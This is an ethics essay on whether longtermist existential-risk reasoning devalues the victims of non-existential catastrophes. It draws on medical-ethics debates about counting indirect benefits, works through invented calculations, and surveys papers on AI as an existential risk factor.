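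The devaluation charge is really several charges, and a person can be guilty of one and innocent of the rest. Suppose a foundation spends half its money on preventing the AI-assisted pandemic that would kill fifty million people. Its staff speak of the possible victims with great feeling, but its board approved the money only because such a pandemic might make extinction more likely. Nobody could accuse this foundation of neglecting pandemics or of being cold, yet a critic might still object to the board's reason, and might wonder what would happen to the money if new research showed that pandemics have no effect on extinction. The critics' texts contain four complaints, which need different evidence and different answers:

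- **Priority:** too few resources go to catastrophes that are not existential.
- **Reasons:** researchers count the deaths for the wrong reason.
- **Attitude:** the language and outlook are callous.
- **Contingency:** concern for the victims would lapse if the link to extinction were cut.

### Priority

Cremer and Kemp's sentence about downgrading other catastrophes and Bostrom's defence of maxipok support the priority complaint most directly. Bostrom warns altruists not to "fritter" their resources away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres takes him to mean poverty relief, and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer called this "harsh language" for describing gifts to the global poor. Bostrom doesn't name any projects, and he goes on to say that altruists should concentrate on existential safety if it does vastly more good than the alternatives. Anyone who accepts that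 it does will find it hard to call his conclusion unfair.

To rebut the complaint, a defender has to show that the money would do more good in its current use. Balwit argues that longtermists ask how to do the most good "on the margin", meaning with the next dollar, given what everyone else is spending. Philanthropists were giving between 5 and 9 billion dollars a year to work on climate change, 25 to 45 times the roughly 200 million that longtermist causes received, and governments and companies were giving hundreds of billions more. Balwit thinks almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on climate change than it does.

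This is a reasonable defence of a small group of donors. It doesn't work as advice to a government, because such donors can leave ordinary disasters to others only while governments keep paying to deal with them. It also doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp's doubt about whether catastrophes can be sorted this way. If nobody can tell which ones would change humanity's long-term course, a rule that funds only the prevention of those is difficult to apply. Beckstead's argument for a dual focus shows that even someone who gives overwhelming weight to the far future can accept part of the complaint. Finding out whether talk of extinction draws money or sympathy away from nearer victims would require evidence about how people behave.

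### Reasons

The complaint about reasons is that we should want to prevent a disaster because of the suffering of the people in it, and that concern about a more distant loss has replaced this reason. Its best support is Cremer and Kemp's phrase "not the suffering or loss of existing humans". Elsewhere in the paper, they write that total utilitarians treat people as containers of value, so that enough possible people can outweigh any number of actual ones.

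Defining a class of disasters by its outcome is weak evidence of indifference to deaths outside it. Doctors define a fatal illness by its outcome, and nobody concludes that they don't care about pain. Balwit similarly says that someone who calls one crime a genocide and another a murder is not condoning the murder. Bostrom and Ord can likewise define a class of disasters by the lack of recovery and still hold that every death outside it matters in itself.

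The arithmetic supports the complaint more strongly than the definition does, because anyone who accepts the calculation using Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives must say that the main reason to prevent a disaster is something other than the deaths it would cause. To answer the complaint, a defender would have to show that those deaths still count in full as a reason, even alongside a larger one. Spending more on pandemic prevention would not answer it, since the imaginary foundation's board has already spent plenty.

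### Attitude

The complaint about attitude applies to Bostrom's two phrases, to the word "fritter", and to the suggestion in note 32 that people might care less about smaller disasters. Context matters a good deal here, because a writer who says that a conventional world war would be extremely horrible, and that the ruin of civilisation might deserve the same attitude as extinction, is not indifferent to either. Even so, Bostrom chose a joke about the moon landing to describe the massacre of most of humanity, and a survivor could reasonably find it cold regardless of the sentence that follows.

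Balwit replies that longtermists in general are not like this. She says that many give to charities for the poor, and that many took up existential risk because they wanted to prevent suffering on the largest scale they could. She adds that nobody would call a campaigner against genocide heartless for not working on homicides. That comparison answers the complaint about priorities but not the one about attitude, since a campaigner against genocide could still speak of murder victims with contempt. Her evidence about what longtermists do is more relevant, although she offers it mostly as her own impression of colleagues. Belfield likewise said that most longtermists began with a commitment to ending extreme poverty and feel torn about their choice.

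Bostrom's phrasing in the two papers is little evidence of whether the escalation argument is sound. If he had written both with perfect tact, his estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives would be the same, and so would the ranking that follows from it. Someone who repeats the argument today need not defend the phrasing.

### Contingency

Torres states the contingency complaint almost outright, writing that on the longtermist view, if disasters don't pose a direct existential risk, "then we ought not to worry much about them". This is Torres's reading of longtermism, and Bostrom never wrote those words. The closest longtermist statement is the tie-breaker sentence that Greaves and MacAskill dropped in 2021. Cremer and Kemp say that under Bostrom's earliest definition, a catastrophe that doesn't threaten technological maturity receives "comparatively little moral consideration".

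The formula for the value of prevention, D + δL, can be used to test this. Without the link to extinction, δ is zero and only D, the deaths, remains. In the invented disaster, the value of prevention then falls from just over a trillion lives to ten million. Someone who followed the formula would still care about preventing it, because ten million lives are a very strong reason to act. But their concern would be about a hundred-thousandth as large, and a donor comparing this disaster with others that still had a link to extinction would probably never get to it.

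Balwit replies that longtermists have other reasons to care about climate change, including the suffering it will cause in the near term. Such reassurances did not satisfy Torres. In a related dispute about whether a theory could favour saving people in rich countries over people in poor ones, Torres argued that a theory with a terrible implication is flawed even if the facts happen to prevent anyone from acting on it.

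To rebut the contingency complaint, a defender has to say what they would do about a disaster that kills ten million people but is certain to leave humanity's prospects unchanged. A defender who uses the full formula can answer that preventing it would be worth a great deal, and can say how much, but one who uses maxipok alone has no reason to prevent it.

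## Does counting a life's indirect effects treat the victims merely as means?

The complaint that researchers count the deaths in a disaster for the wrong reason resembles an older objection to utilitarianism. Critics often accuse utilitarians of treating people as "mere means" to the greater good, a phrase that comes from Immanuel Kant. Chappell (2023) examines whether the accusation is fair in *The Mere Means Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism. Philosophers have debated a very similar question in medical ethics, about whether a doctor who can't save everyone may favour one patient because saving her would help other people.

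### Kant's formula of humanity

Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". To treat someone as an end is to treat them as valuable for their own sake.

Kant's formula forbids treating a person merely as a means, as if being useful were all there was to them. People use each other all the time, and the word "merely" allows for this. Pauline Kleingeld repeats one of Kant's own examples, in which you may use a mason as a means to build a house and the mason may use you as a means to get money. Without "merely", the formula would forbid this, and it would also forbid asking a stranger for directions.

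Philosophers disagree about when using people amounts to treating them merely as means. Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, quotes Ronald Green's proposal that I use people as a "means only" when I use them in ways they could not impartially accept. Kerstein points out that this might permit killing a healthy person to save five others, since some would say that the healthy person could impartially accept it.

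Chappell judges whether someone treats a person merely as a means by what they would give up for that person. A utilitarian who would sacrifice one person to save five would also give up other valuable things, including some of her own interests, to spare that one person, which nobody would do for a mere tool. Utilitarians do value the natural environment merely as a means, because they want to protect it only for the sake of people and other creatures that can feel. Chappell thinks this contrast shows that they value people differently.

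He also distinguishes ending up worse off from counting for less. If friends draw lots for an unpleasant chore, the one who draws the short straw ends up worse off, but the others have not mistreated him.

Chappell argues only that utilitarians and Kantians both regard people as ends and disagree about what follows from that. He doesn't try to refute the usual Kantian view that respecting people requires considering what they consent to, or could reasonably consent to.

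### The pharmacist and the two children

In Chappell's main example, a rescuer has enough medicine to save either one adult or two children, all close to death. Three other children are severely ill and will die before anyone else can help them. The adult is a pharmacist who, if she lives, can make more medicine in time to save those three but not the first two. Giving her the medicine therefore saves four people, while giving it to the two children saves two.

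A utilitarian would save the pharmacist. The philosopher Frances Kamm (1998) objects in *Are There Irrelevant Utilities?* that favouring the person who can produce extra benefits means deciding against the other "on the grounds that he is not a means". This denies the two children equal status as ends in themselves, and so treats them unfairly.

On Kamm's explanation, which du Toit and Millum (2016) quote in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, the rescuer treats the two children as means even though he doesn't use them for anything. In the standard case of treating someone as a means, a person's services are used without considering that person's interests. Here the rescuer considers whether a person could be useful and turns that person away for not being useful.

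Chappell replies that the rescuer counts the pharmacist's life the same as any other, and favours her because three more children will live if she survives. In his view, Kamm herself fails to count people equally, because she gives too little weight to those three children.

Chappell then replaces the pharmacist with a machine, a variation he credits to Toby Ord. The rescuer can give the medicine to the two children now, or put it in a duplicator that will eventually produce enough to save the other three. Someone who chooses the duplicator saves the larger number and treats nobody as a mere means. Chappell asks how saving the pharmacist could be worse, when it saves the same three children and the pharmacist too.

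This is a strong reply to anyone who would use the duplicator. The fact that the medicine would reach the three children through a woman who also needs it, rather than through a machine, seems a poor reason to let them die. But the reply will not persuade people who think the two children deserve some chance of being saved even when the other group is larger, because they would object to the duplicator too.

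Chappell himself doesn't want emergency room doctors to judge how useful their patients are to society. Such judgements would be unreliable and biased towards people with privilege and status, and making them as a policy would stigmatise everyone else. He thinks these harms would probably outweigh the small benefits, so a utilitarian can support the usual medical rule against considering patients' social value.

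### Fairness and the purpose of medicine

In *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003), the bioethicist Dan Brock agrees with Kamm about cases like the pharmacist's, though he relies more on fairness. He separates two questions. One is whether doctors should count benefits other than health, such as the money an employer saves when workers recover. The other is whether they should count indirect benefits, such as the lives of five patients whom a surgeon will save if the doctors save her.

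The idea of separate spheres concerns benefits other than health. It holds that each social activity has its own purpose, which settles how people should distribute its goods. Courts should punish only people who have broken the law, hosts may invite whichever friends they like, and hospitals should treat people according to medical need and how much treatment can help them. Brock doubts that an activity's purpose can settle the matter alone, because people decide what a health system is for. The German state, for example, created its nineteenth-century system partly to strengthen itself with a healthier workforce.

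Brock's own argument relies on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. Broome says that a person has a claim to something when others owe it to them, and that fairness is about satisfying claims. Suppose two groups have the same disease, equally badly, but one group is employed and the other is retired. Treating the workers would also help their employers. That may be a good reason to treat them, but nobody owes the workers treatment for the sake of their employers' profits. The retired patients therefore have an equal claim, and if there isn't enough treatment for everyone, Brock thinks a lottery would be fair.

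Brock would extend this to the surgeon. If the choice is between patient A and a surgeon who would go on to save patient C, he would give each side a chance in proportion to the number of people it includes, just as he would if the medicine itself could save two people on one side and one on the other. But he thinks that enough good to other people could justify choosing the surgeon outright, although this would still be unfair to the patient who lost.

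Bognar and Kerstein (2010), in *Saving Lives and Respecting Persons*, examine the view that everyone has equal worth, however useful they are to others. They consider a rescuer who can save either one person or five. Tossing a coin seems to respect everyone equally. So does a weighted lottery that gives the five a five-in-six chance, and so, arguably, does saving the five outright, because the one person's claim balances one of theirs, leaving four. They conclude that appealing to respect does little to settle how the rescuer should choose.

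### Defences of counting indirect benefits

du Toit and Millum argue that the indirectness of a benefit is never in itself a reason to ignore it. They begin with a case that seems to support the opposite view. In 1962 a hospital in Seattle had room for 17 patients on its new kidney dialysis programme, at a time when about 10,000 Americans were dying of kidney failure each year. A committee chose among the medically suitable candidates by their income, education, marital status and future capacity to help others, among other things. People came to call it the "God Committee", and many thought that it had violated equality.

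Du Toit and Millum think that favouring patients with jobs troubles people for reasons that have nothing to do with the indirectness of the benefits. The practice often worsens existing inequalities. The benefits to everyone else are economic, and spread so thinly that no one gains anything comparable to what the rejected patient loses.

They therefore construct an example without these features. Two patients, C and D, need the same life-saving treatment and only one can have it. D has a sick child, E, who will die unless D lives to care for her. If the doctor ignores indirect benefits, E's interest in staying alive counts for nothing. Du Toit and Millum think that both fairness and Kant's formula require the doctor to count it. They then compare this with a case in which one dose could save either C or, if split, both D and E. Any complaint C has is the same in both cases.

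They also give a clear example of treating people merely as means. A sweatshop owner gives his workers a break mid-shift solely because they then make more clothes. The workers benefit, but that plays no part in his decision. A doctor who counts indirect benefits is different, because the doctor also counts the benefit to each patient, regardless of what else the treatment leads to.

Du Toit and Millum acknowledge that their argument leaves open whether only health benefits should count, and whether tiny benefits to many people can always add up to a large one. It also doesn't address how to distribute benefits fairly once everyone has agreed which ones to count.

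In a 2010 article, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Sigurd Lauridsen defend counting some benefits that have nothing to do with health. They are mainly concerned with how urgent an interest is, and think a health service should sometimes accept worse health results to serve a more urgent interest of another kind. In a passage that Persad and du Toit quote in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Lauridsen argue that health care usually does more to preserve a normal range of opportunities than modest extra income does, so hospitals should not generally neglect unemployed people to treat productive workers better. But basic education can matter as much to a person's opportunities as health does.

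This view permits much less than the utilitarian one. An urgent need elsewhere can outweigh a patient's need, but many small economic gains may not. Its proponents also set aside practical problems of measurement, and admit that it will often be unclear which interest is more urgent.

### From patients to disasters

The charge that the escalation argument treats people merely as means is hard to defend for most mass-casualty events. In the case of the AI-assisted pandemic that would kill fifty million people, officials who stop its makers from building the virus do not use anybody's body or labour to lower extinction risk. They also do not pass over one group for another, as the rescuer passes over the two children, because the same act saves everyone who would have died. Under Green's proposal, it is hard to imagine a potential victim who could not accept being protected.

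The sweatshop owner is a better comparison, since he also benefits people. Officials would resemble him if they followed maxipok alone, but not if they used the full sum, D + δL, because the deaths count in it in their own right.

However, the defences of counting indirect benefits apply only partly to extinction. Chappell's reply to Kamm depends on three sick children who will die if the rescuer ignores them, and Du Toit and Millum's depends on the child E. In the escalation argument, nearly all the lives in an L of 10¹⁶ belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Defenders of person-affecting views dispute that those people have interests anyone could neglect. The medical cases support counting the eight billion people alive now, who would all die in an extinction, but counting the rest requires a separate argument about population ethics.

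Brock's practical worries about indirect effects also apply to extinction. He says that once planners count such effects, they have no obvious place to stop, and their estimates become less reliable the further they look. Du Toit and Millum answer that if policymakers treated indirect benefits as relevant, people would have a reason to collect the missing data. That answer works for the wages a tuberculosis patient's family would lose, but nobody can collect data on how often a pandemic leads to human extinction.

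### When people compete for protection

The complaint about unequal standing is much stronger when there is not enough protection for everyone. In an example with invented figures, a government or foundation has enough vaccine for only one of two regions, each of which would lose a million people without it. One region contains the capital and main laboratories of a nuclear power, and a million deaths there would raise the probability of extinction by one in a million. The other is poor and remote, and the same number of deaths there would raise it by one in ten million.

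If L is eight billion, protecting the first region is worth 1,008,000 lives and protecting the second is worth 1,000,800. The planners would switch to the remote region if more than 7,200 additional people were in danger there. Many people would accept an advantage that small as a way of breaking a near tie.

If L is 10¹⁶, sending the vaccine to the first region is worth about ten billion lives, and sending it to the remote region is worth about one billion. The planners would not switch unless about nine billion more people were in danger in the remote region, which is more than the world's population. The people there still count in the sum, so the planners do not treat them merely as means, but no possible number of them would be enough to change the decision.

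A person in the remote region could reasonably object that her neighbours' lives had made no difference to the decision. Brock makes the same complaint on behalf of the retired patients. She needs the vaccine as badly as anyone in the capital, and loses it because she lives among people whose deaths would affect everyone else less. Chappell's example of drawing lots does not help the planners, because each of the friends had the same chance of drawing the short straw, whereas she had no chance of getting the vaccine.

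Brock also gives the best reply. He thinks counting indirect benefits is more defensible the further a decision is from individual patients. A doctor should be committed to the patient in front of her, but legislators who divide money between health, roads and schools are responsible for all the effects of their decisions, and they aren't rejecting one patient in favour of another. Persad and du Toit similarly argue that health policymakers don't have a doctor's duty to particular patients.

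This reply covers much of disaster prevention. A legislature deciding whether to spend more on pandemics or earthquakes may consider which is more likely to destabilise the world. The reply is weaker for the vaccine, because the planners are then choosing between groups of people with the same need. Brock notices the same problem in his discussion of drug treatment. If a health plan favours treating addiction because of its economic costs, it has the same reason to favour working-age addicts over elderly ones, which repeats the original unfairness.

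Instead of choosing one region outright, planners could divide the stock or hold a lottery in which the more dangerous region has better odds. Brock suggests that people could give indirect benefits some weight, but less than direct ones, and admits that there seems to be no principle for deciding how much. With an L of 10¹⁶, an ordinary discount on indirect benefits would hardly help. Counting escalation at a thousandth of its full value would still leave the first region worth about eleven million lives and the second about two million.

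### Beckstead's rich-country passage

The best-known example of this problem is a few sentences in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later proposed giving equal attention to extinction and to very large disasters. Beckstead asks what follows if the effects of our actions over millions of years matter most. He calls the ordinary, fairly predictable benefits of an action "proximate benefits" and the later consequences "ripple effects". If someone cures a child's blindness, the proximate benefit is the child's better life. The ripple effects include what the child goes on to do at work and what her parents do with the time they no longer spend caring for her.

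He then says that saving lives in poor countries may have significantly smaller ripple effects than saving lives in rich ones, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he says, saving lives in either place is about equally important. But it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal.

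The passage comes from a discussion of how priorities might change if Beckstead's main argument is right. Just before it, he gives another example, saying that he now considers suffering on factory farms much less important, relative to other problems, than he used to. At the start of the thesis, he says he uses words like "important" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world in general, and he sets aside justice and special obligations. He also calls his arguments highly speculative and does not claim great confidence in his conclusion.

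Torres quoted the passage to support the charge that longtermists are committed to helping the rich over the very poor, and argued that this would reinforce racial subordination. Belfield answered that longtermism does not commit anyone to giving money to people who are rich now. Other defenders pointed to the words "other things being equal", since saving a life usually costs far more in a rich country. If it costs a hundred times as much, and the lives saved in the poor country have no ripple effects, the ripple effects of saving the rich-country life would have to be worth more than 99 further lives for the money to do more good there. An acquaintance from Beckstead's student days recalled that he was giving a tenth of his graduate stipend to charities that work on global poverty.

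These replies are good evidence about Beckstead's motives and about where a longtermist should send a donation, but they don't answer the objection about standing, which concerns the case where other things *are* equal. If a rescuer could save either of two strangers at the same cost, Beckstead's remark gives a reason to prefer the one from the richer country. Following it would mean ranking people partly by their economic contribution, as the committee in Seattle did, and would add to the advantages of people who are already better off.

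Even du Toit and Millum's defence gives the passage little support, because the passage has both features that they think explain people's unease. The gains are economic and spread thinly, and the choice makes an inequality worse. Beckstead might answer that those gains are enormous over millions of years. They may be, but his only evidence is two facts about present-day economies. A critic can also doubt the direction of the effect, since inequality between countries may itself make the world less stable.

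A thesis about consequences can legitimately set justice aside. But a conclusion about whom to save then doesn't follow directly from the passage, and Beckstead doesn't draw one that way. The thesis doesn't defend using the ranking to decide whom to save without considering justice.

### The right act for the wrong reason

Suppose nobody has to compete for the officials' help. The officials stop the pandemic mainly to reduce extinction risk, and fifty million people live. Have the officials wronged anyone?

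The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to care about motives as well as acts. In his example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. He might save her after reflecting that she is his wife and that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations. Williams said this man has "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough.

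Someone saved from the pandemic could say something similar. She might have hoped that the prospect of fifty million deaths would be enough to move the officials, without any further thought about the fate of the species. But Williams's example gets much of its force from the marriage, since most people expect love from a husband but not from a health minister. A stranger can reasonably ask the minister to count her death as a serious reason in itself, and the minister can do that while also having a larger reason to act.

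A firefighter puts out a fire in a family's house next to a fuel depot. If the fire had reached the depot, it would have killed thousands. Preventing those deaths is the bigger reason to put the fire out, and the family has no grounds to feel slighted if the firefighter says so, though they would if he added that he would have driven past had the depot been empty.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, usually answer Williams by separating what makes an act right from what people should think about when they act. Peter Railton developed this answer in a 1984 essay on alienation. A consequentialist can believe that love is good because of its results, and for that reason want people to love each other without calculating. Beckstead makes the same distinction about the far future. He does not think it would help if everyone were always thinking about it, and compares the situation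 to that of a trader who earns more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade. He allows that "maximize predictable benefits to people alive today" may often be better advice than aiming at future generations.

This answers much of Williams's objection, and it gives the officials a good reason to think mainly about the people in danger. It is harder to use to defend the escalation argument itself, whose conclusion is about the main reason for preventing a disaster. Its proponents state that reason publicly to persuade donors and governments to act on it, so they can't also call it a background theory that nobody needed to have in mind.

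## Does calling mass catastrophes risk factors answer the charge or repeat it?

An existential risk factor is something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without having to be one. Applying the term to a great war or a pandemic makes much the same point as Bostrom's remarks about ripples and missteps, in calmer language. Defenders can say that this answers the devaluation charge, because people who use the term treat survivable disasters as serious dangers. Critics can say that it repeats the charge, since the disasters are still included for their effect on something else. The term is compatible with either view, so whether the charge holds depends on how much weight the person using it gives to the deaths themselves.

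### What researchers gain from the phrase

Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that people used to divide the field by hazard, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and saw anyone working on broader problems as doing a different kind of project. The idea of a risk factor gives those people a place in the field. Ord found it hard to imagine even very severe warming destroying humanity, though he thought nobody could be more than about 99 per cent sure that humanity would survive it. But a century of quarrels over who should do what about the climate would leave states less prepared for other dangers, and he thinks this indirect effect matters more to existential risk than the direct one. Tallinn's remark about runaway warming, which Torres attacked, considers only the direct effect.

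Ord's other example is mass unemployment caused by AI. Governments that could not support their citizens might try radical policies, which he compares to the twentieth century's experiments with communism and totalitarianism.

Researchers can also compare risk factors with direct risks in the same units. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. Ord's figure of one in sixty for great-power war also includes indirect effects, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. A donor can still compare either one with an estimate for engineered pandemics to judge where the next million dollars would do more.

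The best defence of the phrase "risk factor" is that it describes causes. A doctor who calls diabetes a risk factor for heart disease does not imply that going blind from diabetes is unimportant. Someone can likewise believe both that a great-power war would make extinction more likely and that its victims would be reason enough to prevent it.

### What the phrase leaves in place

Ord modeled his idea of a risk factor on smoking, which differs from diabetes in a way that helps the critics. A health department can value the end of smoking only for the illnesses it would prevent without leaving anyone out. But a war has victims of its own, and an official who valued peace only for its effect on some later catastrophe would leave them out.

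Many of the factors that researchers list do resemble smoking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "risk amplifiers" for conditions that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe, such as races between developers that push them to release systems before testing them properly. Someone can value ending such a race only for its results without slighting anybody. But the devaluation charge applies when the factor is itself a mass-casualty event.

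Cremer and Kemp make this charge against Ord. They describe his framework as a "more moderate version" of Bostrom's, in which large catastrophes deserve some resources because they could indirectly amplify existential risk. They add that he still separates direct risks from risk factors and gives priority to the direct ones. On this reading, Ord's framework gives some weight to preventing a war, but still because of the war's effect on extinction risk rather than the harm to its victims.

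The charge seems fair as an account of how Ord ranks dangers, but it would be unfair as an account of what he cares about. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that climate change could bring "terrible human and environmental catastrophes" on an unprecedented scale, and his earlier work on global poverty led him to create Giving What We Can, a society whose members had by then pledged over 1.5 billion dollars to charities. In the same interview, though, he moves straight from these catastrophes to the question of existential risk, and in his framework the answer to that question determines how much attention climate change should get.

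The framing can also influence which work on a disaster people favour. 80,000 Hours recommends building expertise in the overlap between international conflict and another of its top problems, such as advanced AI, as a particularly promising way to work on war. Monitoring a ceasefire in a regional war would rank lower. But the organisation also recommends the overlap because few people specialise in it, while thousands in governments, universities and think tanks already work on war.

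### Why Cremer and Kemp want more risk factors

Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord's framework but also recommend using more of it. They want the field to lower its threshold for treating a danger as relevant to extinction, and to study more of what Ord calls risk factors, including the global catastrophes that Bostrom's definitions leave out.

The recommendation is consistent with the criticism, because the recommendation is about causes and the criticism is about value. Cremer and Kemp divide the subject into four areas: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the causes of global catastrophes and the causes of extinction. They list global catastrophes among the possible causes of extinction, so risk factors belong to the study of causes. They object to using an estimate of how far a war would raise the chance of extinction to rank whose deaths deserve attention.

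Cremer and Kemp want more factors considered because they think hazards interact with one another and with the weaknesses of the societies they strike. They call "Is this an existential risk?" a naive question because it leads researchers to look for a single hazard that could kill everyone. Ord, for instance, considers supervolcanoes, but Cremer and Kemp point out that a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it set off a chain of failures in critical infrastructure. They would instead ask how much a given event, in a given state of the world, raises the overall likelihood of extinction.

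They also doubt that anyone can separate direct risks from indirect ones. Researchers often call AI that does not share human aims a direct risk, yet accounts of how it would kill everyone also include several speculative steps. If that is right, nearly every danger is a risk factor, and the label no longer marks a disaster as less important. But their doubts about forecasting also apply to the question they would ask instead, which is how much a catastrophe would raise the probability of extinction. Nobody could say with confidence whether the increase would be one in a hundred or one in a million.

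### Three ways to count the deaths

People who agree that a disaster is a risk factor can still disagree about its victims. In terms of the sum D + δL, the deaths prevented plus the escalation value, three positions are possible:

- Escalation only: preventing the disaster is worth δL, and the deaths count only if they change δ. Maxipok gives this answer when someone uses it alone.
- Addition: preventing the disaster is worth D + δL, so each death counts in full beside the effect on extinction.
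- Protected deaths: a government or foundation sets money aside for preventing deaths, or accepts a duty to prevent them, and judges that part of its work by D. It can spend the rest of its money on reducing extinction risk.

All three are compatible with everything Ord says about causes. Asking what each would recommend in two invented cases helps to tell them apart.

### A disaster with no effect on extinction

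Suppose δ is zero, as it could be with good planning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the failure to prevent a catastrophe from the failure to recover from it, and use Q_cat for humanity's chance of avoiding extinction or another permanent loss once a catastrophe has struck. Governments could therefore lower existential risk by preventing catastrophes or by raising Q_cat, perhaps with food stores, shelters and spare parts for power grids.

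If they succeed so well at recovery that Q_cat reaches one, the AI-assisted pandemic could still kill fifty million people, but it could no longer end humanity's future. On the escalation-only position, their success would have removed the case for protecting the victims.

Someone who adds the two values would still count fifty million lives. But if L is 10¹⁶, any other danger that would raise the probability of extinction by more than one in 200 million would take priority, however few people it would kill.

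A protected budget would stay the same, because its size never depended on δ. Likewise, if a health ministry has a duty to protect its citizens from epidemics, it owes them just as much protection after learning that the species would recover.

### A thousand deaths against ten million

In the second case, a government can afford to prevent only one of two disasters. One is an attack on a nuclear-armed state's early-warning station, which would kill 1,000 people and raise the probability of extinction by 2 in 10,000. The other is an influenza pandemic, which would kill ten million people and raise that probability by 1 in 10,000.

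If L is 10¹⁶, the escalation value is two trillion lives for stopping the attack and one trillion for stopping the pandemic. Adding the deaths from each event brings the totals to 2,000,000,001,000 and 1,000,010,000,000. On either the escalation-only position or the addition position, the government should therefore prevent the attack. Addition would favour preventing the pandemic only if the pandemic killed more than a trillion people.

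The two positions rank the events differently when L is small. If L is only the eight billion people now alive, the attack scores 1.6 million on escalation alone and the pandemic scores 800,000, so the attack ranks first. Adding the deaths reverses the order, with about 1.6 million lives for the attack and 10.8 million for the pandemic. With the deaths added, the pandemic ranks first until L reaches just under 100 billion, which is roughly the figure Thorstad's model gives if the risk of extinction is 1 per cent in every century. So the objection that ten million deaths have made no difference applies to adding the deaths only when the future is also assumed to be very large.

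A defender can reply that preventing the attack is correct. On these figures, preventing the pandemic instead gives up a trillion expected lives, and anyone who thinks those lives count should not be shocked that they outweigh ten million. This reply is sound if the figures are. But the real values of δ would be guesses, and a small error in a guess would determine which people the government protects. A planner who admits she cannot tell the two values of δ apart might treat them as equal. She would then choose to prevent the pandemic because of the deaths, but the ten million people would count only as a tie-breaker.

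If some money is reserved for preventing deaths, the government would spend it on the pandemic and its other money on the warning station. But if there is a single fund that can pay for only one of them, this position does not settle which to choose without a further rule about how much of the fund belongs to each purpose.

### Which complaints each position meets

The critics' four complaints were about priority, reasons, attitude and contingency. The table leaves out attitude because a person can hold any of these positions and write about the dead with respect or with contempt. Still, the escalation-only position gives the victims no weight, even if the person who holds it mourns them.

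| Position | Priority: too few resources | Reasons: the deaths count for the wrong reason | Contingency: concern would lapse without the link to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation only | Met only for disasters with a high enough δ | Not met | Not met |
| Addition | Much the same, if L is very large | Met, though the deaths seldom change a decision | Met in principle, seldom in practice |
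| Protected deaths | Met if the reserved share is large | Met if the victims are the reason for it | Met |

The conditions in the last row matter because a foundation could reserve only 1 per cent of its money for ordinary disasters, which would do almost nothing to answer the priority complaint. It could also reserve a large share only because neglecting poor countries would damage its reputation and hinder its work on extinction. It would then still be treating the victims as a means to that work, though indirectly.

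Supporters of a reserved budget must hold that some reasons for action do not belong in the sum D + δL. If that sum measures everything that matters, each dollar in the reserved budget would do more good elsewhere, and the budget should be close to zero. Broome's idea of a claim could supply such a reason, since a state may owe its citizens protection in a way that it does not owe people who may never exist. The same idea would help the woman in the remote region, who lost the vaccine because deaths in her region would do less to endanger everyone else. Under a budget reserved for preventing deaths, her region and the capital would have equal priority, or each would get an even chance.

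Uncertainty about ethics does not obviously justify the budget on its own. Suppose a planner is unsure whether future lives count for as much as present ones, and weights each moral theory by how likely she thinks it is to be true. Cremer and Kemp observe that such methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh its rivals when the future population is very large. If she gives total utilitarianism a one-in-ten chance, her L falls from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁵, and preventing the attack on the warning station still ranks far above preventing the pandemic. To justify the budget, she would have to divide the money among the theories rather than average their answers.

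### Risk factors in research on AI

AI researchers have used the idea of a risk factor to connect two groups who often work separately, those who study the harm AI does now and those who study extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) is an early example. It adopts Ord's definition and counts anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to an existential catastrophe as a risk factor. The paper considers AI that already exists or that people are actively building, and does not assume human-level general intelligence.

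They describe several ways such systems could contribute to the dangers on Ord's list. Rivalry over AI between nuclear-armed states could make a first strike more likely, encourage the development of biological weapons and lead developers to cut corners on safety. Social media algorithms that spread false claims could make people less willing to wear masks or accept vaccines in a pandemic worse than Covid-19. AI surveillance could help a repressive state become permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. They expect AI to do little to increase natural risks such as asteroids, beyond its general effects on politics.

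Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call research on the present harms of AI "long overdue and highly merited", so they are not claiming that those harms matter only as steps towards extinction. They give researchers an additional reason to do this work. That reason is compatible with both the addition position and the protected one, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not rank the harms or divide a budget.

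Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and questions the boundary between the two subjects. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until another shock causes a collapse from which people cannot recover.

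Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has spread through democracies and autocracies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people who no longer trust official information cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have been existential alone.

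Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim about how fast crises spread, but it is much weaker evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since societies recovered from the pandemic.

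Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should give as much attention to how social harms compound into existential threats as to how a superintelligence might fail. That would answer part of the priority complaint. But she also says that not all social risks have existential implications. She does not call the others unimportant, but her argument alone gives funders no reason to support work on them. Studying a biased hiring program that rejects good applicants for years without destabilising anything, for example, would need a different justification.

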